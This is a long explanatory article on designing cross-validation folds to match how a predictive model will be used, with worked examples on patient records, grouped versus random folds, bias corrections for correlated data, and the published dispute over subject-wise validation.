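# Matching cross-validation test folds to the cases a model will face in use

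## What does cross-validation estimate, and when does it describe a model in use?

Cross-validation estimates how large a predictive model's errors will be on new cases. An analyst divides the available data into parts, fits the model on all the parts but one, predicts the outcomes in the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The estimate is the average error over the left-out cases. The common forms of cross-validation date from the 1970s, and it is now among the most widely used methods in statistics and machine learning. People take the estimated error to describe how well a model will perform in use, for instance when it predicts air pollution between monitoring stations or a blood value nobody has measured. Whether they are right depends largely on how the analyst divided the data.

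### Holding out data

A predictive model takes inputs, such as a patient's age and laboratory values, and predicts an outcome. A loss function scores the prediction against the true outcome. Squared-error loss is the square of the difference between them; zero-one loss, common in classification, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average loss on the training data, the cases used to fit the model, usually underestimates the loss on new cases, because fitting adapts the model to chance features of the training data. A fair estimate requires test data, cases not used to fit the model.

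The simplest method is the holdout, in which the analyst splits the data once, trains the model on one part and tests it on the other. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in the size of the test set. A large test set leaves few cases for training, which makes the tested model worse than it needs to be, while a small one gives a noisy score. A common rule of thumb is to use two thirds of the data for training. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds, and holds out each in turn, so that every case is used once for testing and k − 1 times for training. When there are as many folds as cases, the procedure is called leave-one-out.

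In a toy example, six patients stayed in hospital for 3, 5, 4, 6, 7 and 11 days after the same operation, and the model predicts the average stay in its training data. The patients are split, in that order, into three folds of two. With the first fold held out, the other four patients average 7 days, so the squared errors on the held-out pair are 16 and 4. For the second fold, the prediction is 6.5 days and the squared errors are 6.25 and 0.25. For the third, the prediction is 4.5 days and the squared errors are 6.25 and 42.25. The cross-validation estimate is the average of all six squared errors, 12.5. A single holdout would have given 10, 3.25 or 24.25, depending on which pair was held out.

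After the test, the analyst normally refits on all six patients and uses that model, which predicts 6 days. None of the three models behind the figure of 12.5 predicted 6 days.

### The error of a method and the error of a model

The 12.5 could describe either of two quantities. The first is the error of the fitted model, Err_XY, which is its expected loss on a new case with the training data (inputs X and outcomes Y) held fixed. The second is the generalisation error, Err = E[Err_XY], which is the expected loss of the learning method on new data, averaged over all the training sets that the same population might have supplied. Someone about to use a particular model needs Err_XY, while someone comparing learning methods needs Err. The names vary between authors. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026), for example, uses "generalization error" for the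 error of the fitted model and calls Err the average generalization error.

Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to different samples better than it estimates the error of the particular model in hand. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with squared-error loss and normally distributed noise of constant variance. The hospital example is the simplest case of their argument. Suppose that stays follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A model that predicts the sample average m has an expected squared error of σ² + (m − μ)² on a new patient, so its quality depends on how close m is to μ. If we add two days to every stay in the data, every prediction also rises by two days, the errors do not change, and the cross-validation estimate is still 12.5. The estimate therefore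 depends only on the differences between the stays. In a normal sample those differences are statistically independent of m, so we cannot tell from the estimate whether m is close to μ.

With more inputs, the same reasoning holds once their values are fixed, because the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals of the fit, which are independent of the fitted coefficients. Bates and colleagues conclude that cross-validation on a model's own data estimates that model's error no better than cross-validation on another data set with the same input values and freshly drawn outcomes. The difference between the two targets soon becomes negligible next to the noise in the estimate if the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample grows, but not if the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample. The proof covers only the linear model, though earlier writers had noticed a weak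 correlation between cross-validation estimates and the errors of individual models more generally.

A holdout has the advantage that the analyst can release the very model that was tested, but its score is noisy when the test set is small. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two approaches. They treat the errors of models trained on different random splits as scattered around a common mean. They then move the chosen model's holdout score towards the cross-validation average, and move it further when that score is noisier. In their simulations, the plain cross-validation average was closer than the holdout score to a specific model's error when the test set was small, and the holdout score was closer when the test set was large and the training set small. This is compatible with the result for linear regression, because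 an average can be a fair guess at one model's error even when nothing indicates whether that error is above or below the average.

The difference between the generalisation error and an individual model's error matters less for designing folds than it might seem. The generalisation error is the mean of the individual models' errors, so a fold scheme that badly misestimates one will usually misestimate the other. Hornung and colleagues rely on this when they study only the generalisation error.

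### Slightly smaller training sets

The models tested in cross-validation also differ from the final model because they are trained on fewer cases. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80 per cent of the data, so *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) defines its target as the expected loss of a model fitted to that smaller number of cases. In the hospital example, the expected squared error with n training patients is σ²(1 + 1/n). This is 1.25σ² for the tested models, which train on four patients, and about 1.17σ² for the final model, which trains on six. Cross-validation therefore overstates the final model's error by about 7 per cent on average. Leave-one-out, which trains on five, overstates it by about 3 per cent. Systematic overstatement of error is called pessimistic bias, and systematic understatement is called optimistic bias.

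If the number of inputs stays fixed as the sample size n grows, the effect shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes too small to distinguish from noise. Bates and colleagues point out that it can persist when there are many inputs relative to the number of cases, and that using more folds reduces it.

### When random folds are enough

Everything so far assumes the observations are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means every case, past or future, comes from the same population by the same process. "Independent" means one case gives no information about another beyond what it reveals about that population. Balls drawn at random from an urn, each put back before the next draw, satisfy both conditions.

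Under these conditions, random cross-validation, which assigns individual observations to folds at random, is adequate. A held-out case is related to the remaining data in the same way that the next case from the population will be related to the full data. The only difference is that cross-validation trains the model on slightly fewer cases.

Cross-validation does not always need independent data, however. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, state a weaker condition. Setting aside the difference in training size, cross-validation is unbiased if the held-out case and the data left for training have the same joint distribution as a future case and the data that will train the final model. Correlated data can satisfy this condition. Suppose each patient has a personal baseline that raises or lowers all of that patient's measurements. If the future cases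 are further measurements from the same patients, taken in the same way, a random split matches the model's use, because in both the test and use the model can learn the baseline from a patient's other records. Rabinowicz and Rosset therefore object to the widespread belief that correlation by itself rules out ordinary cross-validation. In their account, the estimate is biased when the training folds help to predict a held-out case more than the final training data will help to predict a future one. The covariance between predictions and outcomes determines the size of the bias.

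### Deployment risk

Deployment is the use of the finished model on cases whose outcomes are not yet known. Unlike the quantities above, the deployment risk is the expected loss over those cases, whether or not the sample resembles them.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, give the idea a form that is useful well beyond maps. They describe each prediction as a task with two components: the inputs x, and a measure d of how difficult the case is given the training data, such as its distance from the nearest training observation. The deployment risk of a model f is the average of its loss over the distribution of tasks in use,

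R_deploy(f) = E[L(T, f)], with tasks T = (x, d) drawn from P_target.

Cross-validation averages the same loss over another distribution, P_CV, which depends on how the data entered the sample and how the analyst split them. The estimate is approximately unbiased if the two distributions match. Brenning and Suesse divide cross-validation into two steps, generating tasks by choosing a split and then averaging the losses. An analyst can change the folds in the first step or weight the losses in the second.

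### The two-part principle

Hornung and colleagues reviewed methods for five kinds of data that break the usual assumptions, including clustered, spatial and drifting data, and found that the recommended methods follow one rule. In each round, the test data should reflect the new observations to which the model will be applied, and the training data should resemble the full data set used to fit the final model. Their preprint dates from October 2023. The final version, published in Statistical Science in August 2026, keeps the same rule and adds a study on real data.

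Rabinowicz and Rosset's earlier condition is similar to this rule but stricter. It is precise, but it requires two joint distributions to be equal, which an analyst can seldom verify. With knowledge of the application, an analyst can at least argue about whether the two-part rule holds. The first part of the rule concerns the cases used to test the model, and the second concerns the model being tested. A scheme can satisfy one part and violate the other, because removing cases to make the test more realistic leaves fewer for training. Hornung and colleagues call the principle merely suggestive, since it points to candidate schemes for a new situation but simulations or theory must then show that a candidate works.

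### How a split can fail to match

An invented data set illustrates the possible failures. Five clinics have pooled 3,000 blood-test records from 300 patients, collected over six years. They want a model that predicts a patient's haemoglobin level from age, diagnosis and the other blood values.

Test cases can be related to the training cases in a way that cases in use will not be. A random split spreads each patient's records across the folds, so nearly every test record has others from the same patient in the training data. If the model is meant for new patients, it will not have been trained on any of their records.

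Even when that relation is right, the mix of test cases can be wrong. Some patients with chronic illness contributed sixty records each, while others contributed only two. An average over records then mostly measures the model's performance on the chronically ill, which is misleading if the clinics will use the model once for each newly registered patient. The remedy is to weight the losses or change which cases count in the test. Keeping each patient's records in one fold does not correct the imbalance.

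The training set used in a fold can also differ from the final one in size or make-up. Suppose one clinic supplied half the records and is the only one that treats blood cancers. When that clinic is held out, the model being tested has trained on half the data and no patients with blood cancer, whereas the final model will train on all the records. The estimated error may well be too high. Such mismatches can offset each other, so an estimate close to the true error doesn't show that the design is sound.

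Whether the test folds match the cases the model will face depends on how the clinics intend to use it. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise analysts to decide what will be new at deployment (a record, a patient or a centre) before choosing a split. For the haemoglobin model, the choices might be as follows.

| Intended use | What is new in use | What the analyst holds out |
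|---|---|---|
| Filling scattered gaps in the existing records | A single value from a known patient | Records chosen at random |
| Predicting the next visit of current patients | A later date | The latest records of each patient |
| Predicting for new patients at the same clinics | The patient | All records of some patients |
| Introducing the model at a sixth clinic | The clinic and its patients | All records of one clinic |

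Among the uses in the table, random cross-validation is right without changes only for filling gaps, provided the gaps occur at random. Patients' other records, both earlier and later, will be available when the model is used, so they belong in the training folds. If the task is to predict the next visit, a random split would let the model learn from measurements taken after that visit, which a clinic would not have when making the prediction.

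Estimating how a model will perform on new patients calls for grouped cross-validation, which assigns all of a patient's data to the same fold. For any claim about new patients, the number of independent units is the number of patients. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people, which count as 30 independent units. In the same way, the clinics' 3,000 blood tests count as 300. Repeating a random split many times and averaging the results makes the estimate more stable, but it still describes performance on patients whose other tests were used to train the model.

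To estimate how well the model will perform at a sixth clinic, the analyst can hold out each of the five clinics in turn. Each round tests a model trained on four clinics, while the final model will be trained on all five. This is the right test of performance at a new clinic, but five clinics are a very small sample of those where the model might be used.

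## Why does random splitting misjudge the error when observations are related?

A random split of the clinics' blood tests lets the model train on other records from the test patients, but it will have no such records for new patients. A simple statistical model shows how much this overlap lowers the estimated error.

### The value of a patient's other records

Suppose that each of the 300 patients contributed exactly ten of the 3,000 haemoglobin measurements, and ignore age, diagnosis and the other inputs for now. In a random-intercept model, record j of patient i is

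y_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij.

Here μ is the average over all patients, b_i is the patient's offset (the random intercept), and e_ij is the variation from one test to the next. The b_i have variance 1, the e_ij have variance 0.25, and all are independent of one another. Two records from the same patient share an offset, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Records from different patients are uncorrelated.

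Three hundred patients are enough to pin down μ almost exactly, which leaves only the offset to estimate. If the training data contain m other records from the patient, the best linear prediction starts at μ and moves most of the way towards the average of those m records. Its expected squared error is

0.25 + 1/(1 + 4m).

The 0.25 comes from the new test, and no model can remove it. The second term is the remaining uncertainty about the patient's offset. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each record from nine others of the same patient, so its expected error is 0.25 + 1/37, or about 0.28. A new patient has no records in the training data, so the expected error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Random cross-validation would therefore give less than a quarter of the error that the clinics would see with new patients.

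Using fewer folds hardly helps, because having just one other record from the same patient in the training data reduces the error from 1.25 to 0.45. Two-fold cross-validation leaves about half of a patient's other records in the training data, so it still gives an error estimate of about 0.31.

If the clinics instead want to predict further tests of the same 300 patients, and each patient's personal level stays the same, the random split is right. The final model will have all ten records of each patient and an expected error of 0.25 + 1/41, about 0.27, which the random split overstates by only 1 per cent. Grouped cross-validation is misleading here because it tests the model only on patients whose records were left out of training. It gives an error of 1.25, more than four times the true figure, so the clinics might discard a model that would have predicted well.

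Statistical work on grouped data also distinguishes predictions for new groups from predictions for groups with training data. *Gradient Boosted Mixed Models* (2025) derives a separate prediction variance for each case. Like the calculation above, it ignores the error in the estimated average. The modelling package *NoLimits.jl* (2026) can hold out single observations to test predictions for known individuals, or all of an individual's observations to test predictions for new ones.

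### How a model recognises the patient

The calculation assumed that the inputs identify the patient, because the model can use a personal offset only if they do. If the only input were the weekday of the test, the model would predict roughly μ for everybody, and its error would be about 1.25 under either kind of split.

A person's records can be identifiable without a name or patient number, because a combination of age, diagnosis and a dozen other blood values can be nearly unique. A flexible learner can then base its prediction on the few training records most like the test record, many of which will come from the same person. Brain recordings can be just as distinctive. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) describes a classifier trained only to recognise individuals, without access to their diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it recognised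 perfectly separated people with major depression from the others.

A permutation test can reveal the problem. The analyst shuffles the diagnoses between people, giving all of one person's records the same random label, and then trains and tests on a random split of the records. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the disease, so accuracy consistently above chance must come from recognising people. This form of the test works only if each person has a single label. *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications* (2019) applied it to data on Parkinson's disease. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (2021) used the same shuffling on movement recordings, after a classifier had identified each child without error.

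Even when the inputs do not identify patients, a weaker dependence remains because every training record affects the fitted model. For example, if the model always predicts the average of the training records, the nine other records from the held-out record's patient pull that average towards the patient's own level. With 300 patients, this lowers the cross-validation estimate by a negligible 0.006. With only five patients, the expected error on a new patient is 1.46, but leave-one-out gives 1.09 on average. Data sets with few groups can therefore produce a noticeable bias even when the model cannot distinguish between patients.

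### The condition for an unbiased estimate

The condition that Rabinowicz and Rosset set for unbiased cross-validation, that held-out and future cases relate to the training data in the same way, accounts for the errors in both directions. With T₋ₖ for the training folds, it becomes

P(y_k | x_k, T₋ₖ) = P(y_te | x_te, T₋ₖ),

where k marks the held-out case and "te" a case in use. The proof is short. Each loss in cross-validation is a function of a test case and a training set. If that pair has the same joint distribution in the test as in use, every function of it has the same expected value, including the loss.

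This argument does not depend on the learning algorithm, so it applies to random forests as well as to linear regression, and the analyst does not have to specify the distributions in full. Rabinowicz and Rosset worked with squared error. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) shows that the condition is sufficient for any loss function.

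The condition can fail even when the sample contains no correlation. Suppose the clinics have one record from each patient and want to predict each patient's second. The 300 records are independent, and random cross-validation gives an error of 1.25, because no held-out record comes from a patient in the training data. In use, every patient will have one earlier record, and a model that uses it will have an error of 0.45.

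Rabinowicz and Rosset argue that correlation alone does not make ordinary cross-validation misjudge the error. They mainly criticize a 2017 guide to cross-validation in ecology by Roberts and colleagues, which they read as treating ordinary cross-validation as too optimistic whenever data are dependent. Little, Varoquaux and colleagues also warn, in a 2017 paper on medical data, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, that holding out whole subjects is not always a valid substitute for holding out records.

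### Correcting the estimate instead of the folds

An analyst whose random folds violate the condition can change the folds or keep them and correct the result. Rabinowicz and Rosset derived a correction for linear predictors, in which each prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Ordinary least squares, ridge regression and Gaussian process regression all have this form once their tuning parameters are fixed. The corrected estimate is

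CV_c = (1/n)‖y − Hy‖² + (2/n)[tr(H Cov(y, y)) − n h_te Cov(y_tr, y_te)].

The first term is the ordinary cross-validation estimate. Row k of the matrix H contains the weights that produce the prediction for case k, with zeros for every case in k's fold, including k itself. Hy is the list of cross-validated predictions, and the term averages their squared errors.

The second term, tr(H Cov(y, y)), measures how strongly the predictions covary with the outcomes they are tested against. The trace sums one covariance per held-out case. If the outcomes are independent, each covariance is zero because no case contributes to its own prediction.

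The last term subtracts the covariance that will also be present in use. The vector h_te holds the weights for a future case, and Cov(y_tr, y_te) is the covariance between its outcome and the training outcomes. This covariance is zero for a new patient. When future cases relate to the training data exactly as the held-out cases do, the last two terms cancel, so no correction remains.

The factor of 2 comes from expanding the square. The expected squared error of a prediction equals the variance of the outcome, plus the variance of the prediction, plus the squared difference between their means, minus twice their covariance. Under the theorem's assumptions, only the covariance differs between testing and use.

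The correction is easy to check for the model that predicts the overall average. With five patients and 50 records, every weight in H outside the diagonal is 1/49. Each held-out record has a covariance of 1 with the nine other records from the same patient, so the correction is 2 × 9/49, or 0.37. Adding this to the average leave-one-out estimate of 1.09 gives the correct error of 1.46.

The formula assumes that the weights for future cases have the same distribution as the weights for held-out ones, so the same prediction rule must apply to both. For a model that uses personal offsets, correcting the leave-one-out estimate of 0.28 gives 2.22, well above the 1.25 calculated for new patients. The 2.22 is the error of a rule that gives a new patient an offset learned from somebody else. A sensible clinic would predict the overall average for a new patient, so it should cross-validate and correct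 that rule. The higher figure would be right if the same groups returned with new offsets and the model kept using the old ones. Rabinowicz and Rosset mention such a case, in which a model fitted to cities at one time predicts outcomes in the same cities at another.

### Tests of the correction

Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated data in clusters of 50 observations, each containing five subclusters of ten. They fitted the model by generalised least squares, a form of linear regression that allows for correlation between outcomes, and estimated its error on entirely new clusters. With 400 observations, the true error was 60.00. Over 1,000 simulated samples, the corrected estimate averaged 60.1, whether they supplied the true variances or estimated them from the data, while the ordinary cross-validation estimate was too low. Generalised least squares does not estimate any cluster's offset, but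 the offsets in the sample still affect its coefficients, much as the five patients affected the overall average.

The estimate was still imprecise after the bias was removed. With 300 observations, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate was 14.43 with known variances and 16.04 with estimated ones. With 500 observations, these fell to 11.25 and 11.93. An estimate from a single data set could easily be off by a fifth of the true error.

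In a second simulation, the new observations came from known clusters but new subclusters, so part of the correlation would remain when the model was used. The correction covered only the part due to the subclusters, and it again removed the bias. Corrected cross-validation also picked the best of eight candidate models more often than ordinary cross-validation when the model used the estimated cluster offsets. With generalised least squares, where the bias was smaller, the two methods did equally well. Rabinowicz and Rosset caution that an unbiased estimate can still rank models wrongly if it is noisy.

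They also tried the method on 737,577 Black Friday purchases by 5,891 customers of a retail store. They trained models on all the purchases of 100 random customers, tested them on 900 others, and repeated this 50 times. For all three candidate models, the corrected estimate was closer to the test error than the ordinary cross-validation estimate was. Using the corrected estimate also led to the correct choice, the smallest model, whose only input was the product category. Ordinary cross-validation led to a model with additional customer information. In California housing data, by contrast, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error less for the largest model than for the smaller ones, so the bias can favour models that are too large or too small.

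The correction depends on the covariance matrix, which analysts must usually estimate. The simulations used estimated variances but the correct correlation structure, so they do not show what happens when the structure is wrong. The results on real data are somewhat reassuring, because nobody knew the true structure there. With few groups, the correction tends to be large, and there tends to be little evidence about the variance between groups. In the example with five patients, the whole correction is proportional to a variance that the analyst would have to estimate from five offsets.

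The theorem also requires new cases to have the same marginal distribution as those in the sample, meaning the same distribution when each case is considered on its own. Their relation to the training data may differ. If the clinics' future patients are older or sicker than past patients, the formula does not apply.

Rabinowicz and Rosset prefer their correction to holding out each cluster in turn, partly because that method fixes the number of folds and can be biased when clusters differ in size. The fixed number of folds matters less when there are many groups, because an analyst can put several in one fold. Grouped folds also need no covariance matrix and work with any learner, so they are the simpler choice for predicting new groups when there are enough groups to hold out. The correction is more useful when groups are few or when the new cases will share only part of the sample's correlation.

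### Extensions beyond linear models

Yuval and Rosset extend the correction to other learners and losses. They consider losses of the form

L(y, ŷ) = L₁(ŷ) − L₂(ŷ)·y + L₃(y),

where ŷ is the prediction. Only the middle part combines the prediction with the outcome, so only that part can differ on average between the test and use if the marginal distributions match. The bias is the covariance of L₂(ŷ) with the outcome in cross-validation, minus the same covariance in use. For squared error, L₂(ŷ) is 2ŷ, which leads back to the earlier formula. Every loss for a two-class problem fits the pattern, because the outcome can only be 0 or 1. For zero-one loss, L₂(ŷ) is 2ŷ − 1.

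For most learners, no formula gives this covariance, so Yuval and Rosset estimate it by simulation. They fit a model with random effects, repeatedly draw new effects and outcomes from it, retrain the learner on each simulated data set and measure how its predictions vary with the simulated outcomes. Because this can require too much computation, they approximate the refitted model, retrain a neural network briefly from its existing parameters, or treat all but its last layer as fixed.

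In a simulated classification problem with 110 observations from ten entities on five days, three models were compared by cross-entropy, a loss that scores predicted probabilities. Ordinary cross-validation ranked them in the reverse of their true order, while the corrected estimate ranked them correctly. In a simulation with counts as outcomes, full retraining removed the bias and the faster approximation removed most of it.

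Yuval and Rosset then trained a neural network to detect smiles in about 2,000 photographs of 100 celebrities and tested it on 900 other people. Over 200 repetitions, the last-layer method recovered most of the gap between the cross-validation estimate and the true error. For a network that predicted whether Airbnb properties in New York listed hot water as a feature, the correction worked well for zero-one loss but missed the long tail of very large errors under cross-entropy. Yuval and Rosset expect their shortcuts for neural networks to underestimate the bias, because the shortcuts limit how far the retrained model can move. They leave differences in the distribution of the inputs to future work.

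A bias correction can also be part of the learner. In *Trees-Based Models for Correlated Data* (2021), Rabinowicz and Rosset add one to the loss used to choose where a regression tree splits the data.

Generalised cross-validation estimates the error on new data by scaling up the training error, without refitting the model. In *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) analyse it for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They allow both the inputs and the noise to be correlated between observations. The ordinary method then fails, and under strong correlation the earlier corrections they tested gave error estimates that were too low or too high.

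Atanasov and colleagues' version of generalized cross-validation, CorrGCV, becomes exact as the numbers of inputs and observations grow in proportion, provided the noise has the same correlation pattern as the inputs and the analyst knows that pattern. They also extend the method to test cases correlated with the training data, and calculate how much testing on the near future of a time series understates the error further ahead.

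### How common the fault is

Mismatched test data are common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields that together identified data leakage in 294 papers. They define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. This relationship is absent from the cases the researchers make claims about, so it usually inflates the reported performance.

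One of the survey's three main categories of leakage is a test set that does not come from the distribution of scientific interest. This includes training on data from after the test period, choosing an unrepresentative test sample, and dependence between training and test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns cases with the same dependence, which is the same exception Rabinowicz and Rosset make. Their example of leakage through dependence is a study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images but tested the model on patients who were also in the training data.

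The two have since expanded the survey online, in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest table, from May 2024, lists 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. Eighteen of the reviews report test sets that were mismatched in some way, and 11 of those report dependence between training and test data. The 648 papers include some with other errors, such as having no separate test set, so the total is not a count of papers with badly matched folds.

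These figures do not give a rate for science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had found errors. They consider their count a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. Among reviews that list dependence as the only fault, the share of affected papers varies widely: all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging, 42 of 59 in one of molecular biology, and 18 of 122 in one of neuroimaging.

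## Will the model be used on new groups or on groups it has already seen?

Holding out whole groups gives the right estimate only if the model will be used on new groups. Medical researchers have argued in print about whether to do it, even though the choice looks easy once the intended use is stated. In their experiments, holding out whole groups instead of splitting them across folds changed the estimate by anywhere from almost nothing to 47 percentage points.

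### Holding out whole groups

In grouped cross-validation, the analyst first decides what counts as a group, such as a patient, a household or a hospital. The analyst then randomly assigns whole groups to k folds, keeping all of a group's records together. In each round, the model trains on the groups outside one fold and predicts every record inside it. Any step that learns from the data, such as scaling or selecting inputs, uses only the training groups. With the clinics' 300 patients and five folds, each round trains on 240 patients and tests on 60. The analyst can then average the losses over records, or first within each patient and then over patients, depending on whether the clinics care about the typical record or the typical patient.

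Grouped cross-validation with one group per fold is called leave-one-subject-out when each group is a person and leave-one-site-out when each group is a hospital. Hornung and colleagues trace the grouped method to a 2008 proposal by Brenning and Lausen for data that come in pairs.

Groups are often nested, as patients are within hospitals. An analyst testing a model for use at a new hospital holds out whole hospitals. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) compared random folds with folds made of whole sources, such as hospitals, on heart recordings. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation overestimated performance at new sources, even when it pooled several sources before splitting at random. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

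Cross-study validation trains a model on one study and tests it on each of the others, so five studies give 20 scores. Bernau and colleagues used it in 2014 and, according to Hornung and colleagues, found that learners can rank differently when tested on new studies than when tested on the studies they were trained on. The scores measure how well a model trained on one study predicts another. They are less informative about a final model trained on all five studies, because each tested model was trained on only one. Leaving out one study at a time and training on the other four keeps the training data closer to the final set.

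### Four people and their walking speeds

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, call random folds record-wise and grouped folds subject-wise. They illustrate the difference with four imaginary people, two healthy people who walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second and two people with Parkinson's disease who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person's speed is constant, each contributes ten records, and the model has to diagnose the disease from speed alone.

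If one record from the slow healthy walker is held out alone, the training data still contain that person's other nine records, all at 0.4 metres per second and labelled healthy. Neither patient walks at that speed, so the model is certain to label the held-out record correctly. The same is true of the other three people's records, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

With grouped folds, the model must classify each person using only data from the other three. The patients are slower on average, so a sensible rule labels fast walkers healthy and slow walkers ill. This rule is right about the fastest and slowest people and wrong about the two in between, so accuracy is about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

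The gap depends on the learner as well as on the data, and the same is true in the experiments below. Only a learner that can attach a separate label to each speed can reach the 100 per cent. A rule with a single cut-off gets at most three of the four people right (75 per cent), even under random folds. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training record, would drop from 100 per cent to zero, because each of the four is closest in speed to somebody with the opposite diagnosis.

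### Random and grouped folds in real and simulated data

Saeb and colleagues then used a public data set in which 30 people carried a smartphone while sitting, standing, lying, walking and climbing up or down stairs. It has 10,299 records, each made of 561 features from 2.56 seconds of movement. They used random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to recognise the activity. With grouped folds, the error was 27 per cent for two people and two folds. With all 30 people, it fell to 9 per cent with two folds and about 7 per cent with 30. With random folds, the error was about 2 per cent throughout, even with only two people.

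The falling error under grouped folds shows the forest learning from a wider range of people. An analyst who saw only the steady 2 per cent error would conclude that two volunteers were enough.

This comparison sets one estimate against another, without an independent measure of the truth. Saeb and colleagues supplied one by simulation. Feature n in record r of person s had the value

y_srn = aβ_s + bu_sn + cv_srn + dε_n,

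where β_s is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people. The term u_sn is a lasting peculiarity of the person, v_srn varies from record to record, and ε_n is common to everybody. All three are standard normal. They fixed a at 0.5 and d at 0.1 and varied b and c between 0 and 2. Each data set had between 4 and 32 people, half of them patients, with 100 records per person and ten features. Ten further simulated people, whom neither kind of fold had used, provided the true error.

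Grouped folds gave estimates close to the true error and tracked it as the number of people changed. Random folds greatly underestimated it. When there were few people, making them more different from one another (a larger b) sharply raised the grouped estimate but did not change the random one, because the forest had already trained on records from nearly everyone. The gap narrowed as people were added, since individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group, but it remained at 32 people.

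Saeb and colleagues also reviewed studies that predicted clinical outcomes from smartphones or wearable sensors. Of 62 eligible papers, 28 used random folds and 34 used grouped folds. Among the 47 papers that reported enough to calculate classification error, the median was 5.6 per cent with random folds and 13.0 per cent with grouped folds. Median citations per paper were similar, at 9.0 for random folds and 10.5 for grouped folds.

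The count is the more reliable of these results. The papers covered different diseases and devices, so we cannot attribute all of the difference in median error to the folds, although it is in the direction the simulation predicts.

### The dispute over subject-wise folds

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux reviewed the paper before publication. Their objections appeared in 2017 with a reply, as *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*.

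Little argues that a person's records may not depend on one another. He proposes a mixture model in which records arise independently but their values cluster by person. Under this model, a random split gives the training and test data the same distribution. Holding out a person removes a whole cluster from the training data, so the two distributions differ, and the predictive model underfits because its training data lack part of the pattern. Little offers this as another explanation for the higher errors under grouped folds. In support, he cites voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. For the feature he plots, every person's values were distributed differently from everyone else's, yet the average serial correlation within a person was only 0.06 in absolute size.

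Little's argument holds if future records come from the people in the study, because the mixture of clusters then stays the same. A new patient's records form a cluster that was not in that mixture. They will differ from the training data just as a held-out person's records do, so the model will also face the mismatch Little describes when it is used on new patients.

The low serial correlation doesn't support his argument either. A correlation computed within one person is based only on departures from that person's own average. In the random-intercept model of the haemoglobin example, those departures are independent, so the serial correlation is zero, but two records from the same patient still have a correlation of 0.8 across the population.

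Little makes a stronger point when he says that grouped folds do not remove confounding. In his example, all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients. A model can then diagnose the disease by detecting signs of age, and it will do so equally well for people outside the training data, because every held-out person shows the same link between age and illness. The estimate is therefore too optimistic for a clinic where healthy and ill people are of similar age. Worse, readers may trust the estimate because the folds follow the rules.

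He advises running both kinds of fold and treating an unexpected gap between their estimates as a warning that the model recognises individuals. This takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the analyst cannot use the gap to decide which estimate applies, and a small gap does not rule out confounding by age.

Varoquaux accepts much of the warning about confounding but holds that in a clinical application the intended use should decide the folds. He defines the generalisation error as an average over training sets and new cases, then adds a variable Z that records which person each case belongs to. For diagnosis in new people, the error is also averaged over Z, so all of a person's data must be in either the training set or the test set. For a prognosis that draws on the person's past, Z is fixed, and each person's data should appear in both sets. Rabinowicz and Rosset draw the same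 distinction using joint distributions.

Varoquaux also gives two examples from brain imaging where holding out people would not have been enough. In one, researchers looked for signs of autism that would carry over between scanning sites, so they held out entire sites. In the other, researchers predicted age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which blurs the image, so a model could predict age from the blur. The researchers therefore tested the model on a subset of people chosen so that age and movement were uncorrelated. Varoquaux warns against selecting the training data in the same way, because the model would lose information and would work only for people who move roughly as much as those kept in the data.

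He advises against leaving out one case at a time, though this is common in medical imaging. A single case gives a poor measure of the error, and he says that having many folds does not make up for it. He recommends repeatedly drawing test sets of 10 to 20 per cent of the data. When the data are grouped by person, this means holding out several people at a time.

In their reply, Saeb and colleagues stand by all three claims that Little had criticized. They argue that any lasting personal trait, such as nose length, lets a model "diagnose" any disease in a small sample. They agree that grouped folds can still overstate a model's performance, because developers who adjust a method after seeing its results have used the held-out people, even if the algorithm has not. To address this, they recommend isolating a test set from the start or running a pre-registered replication. They also doubt that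 start-ups relying on record-wise results for diagnosis would succeed.

For diagnosis in new patients, the reply is convincing, and the simulation, which has a separate measure of true error, supports it. Little's point about confounding still holds because it concerns who entered the study, which assigning the same people to different folds cannot change.

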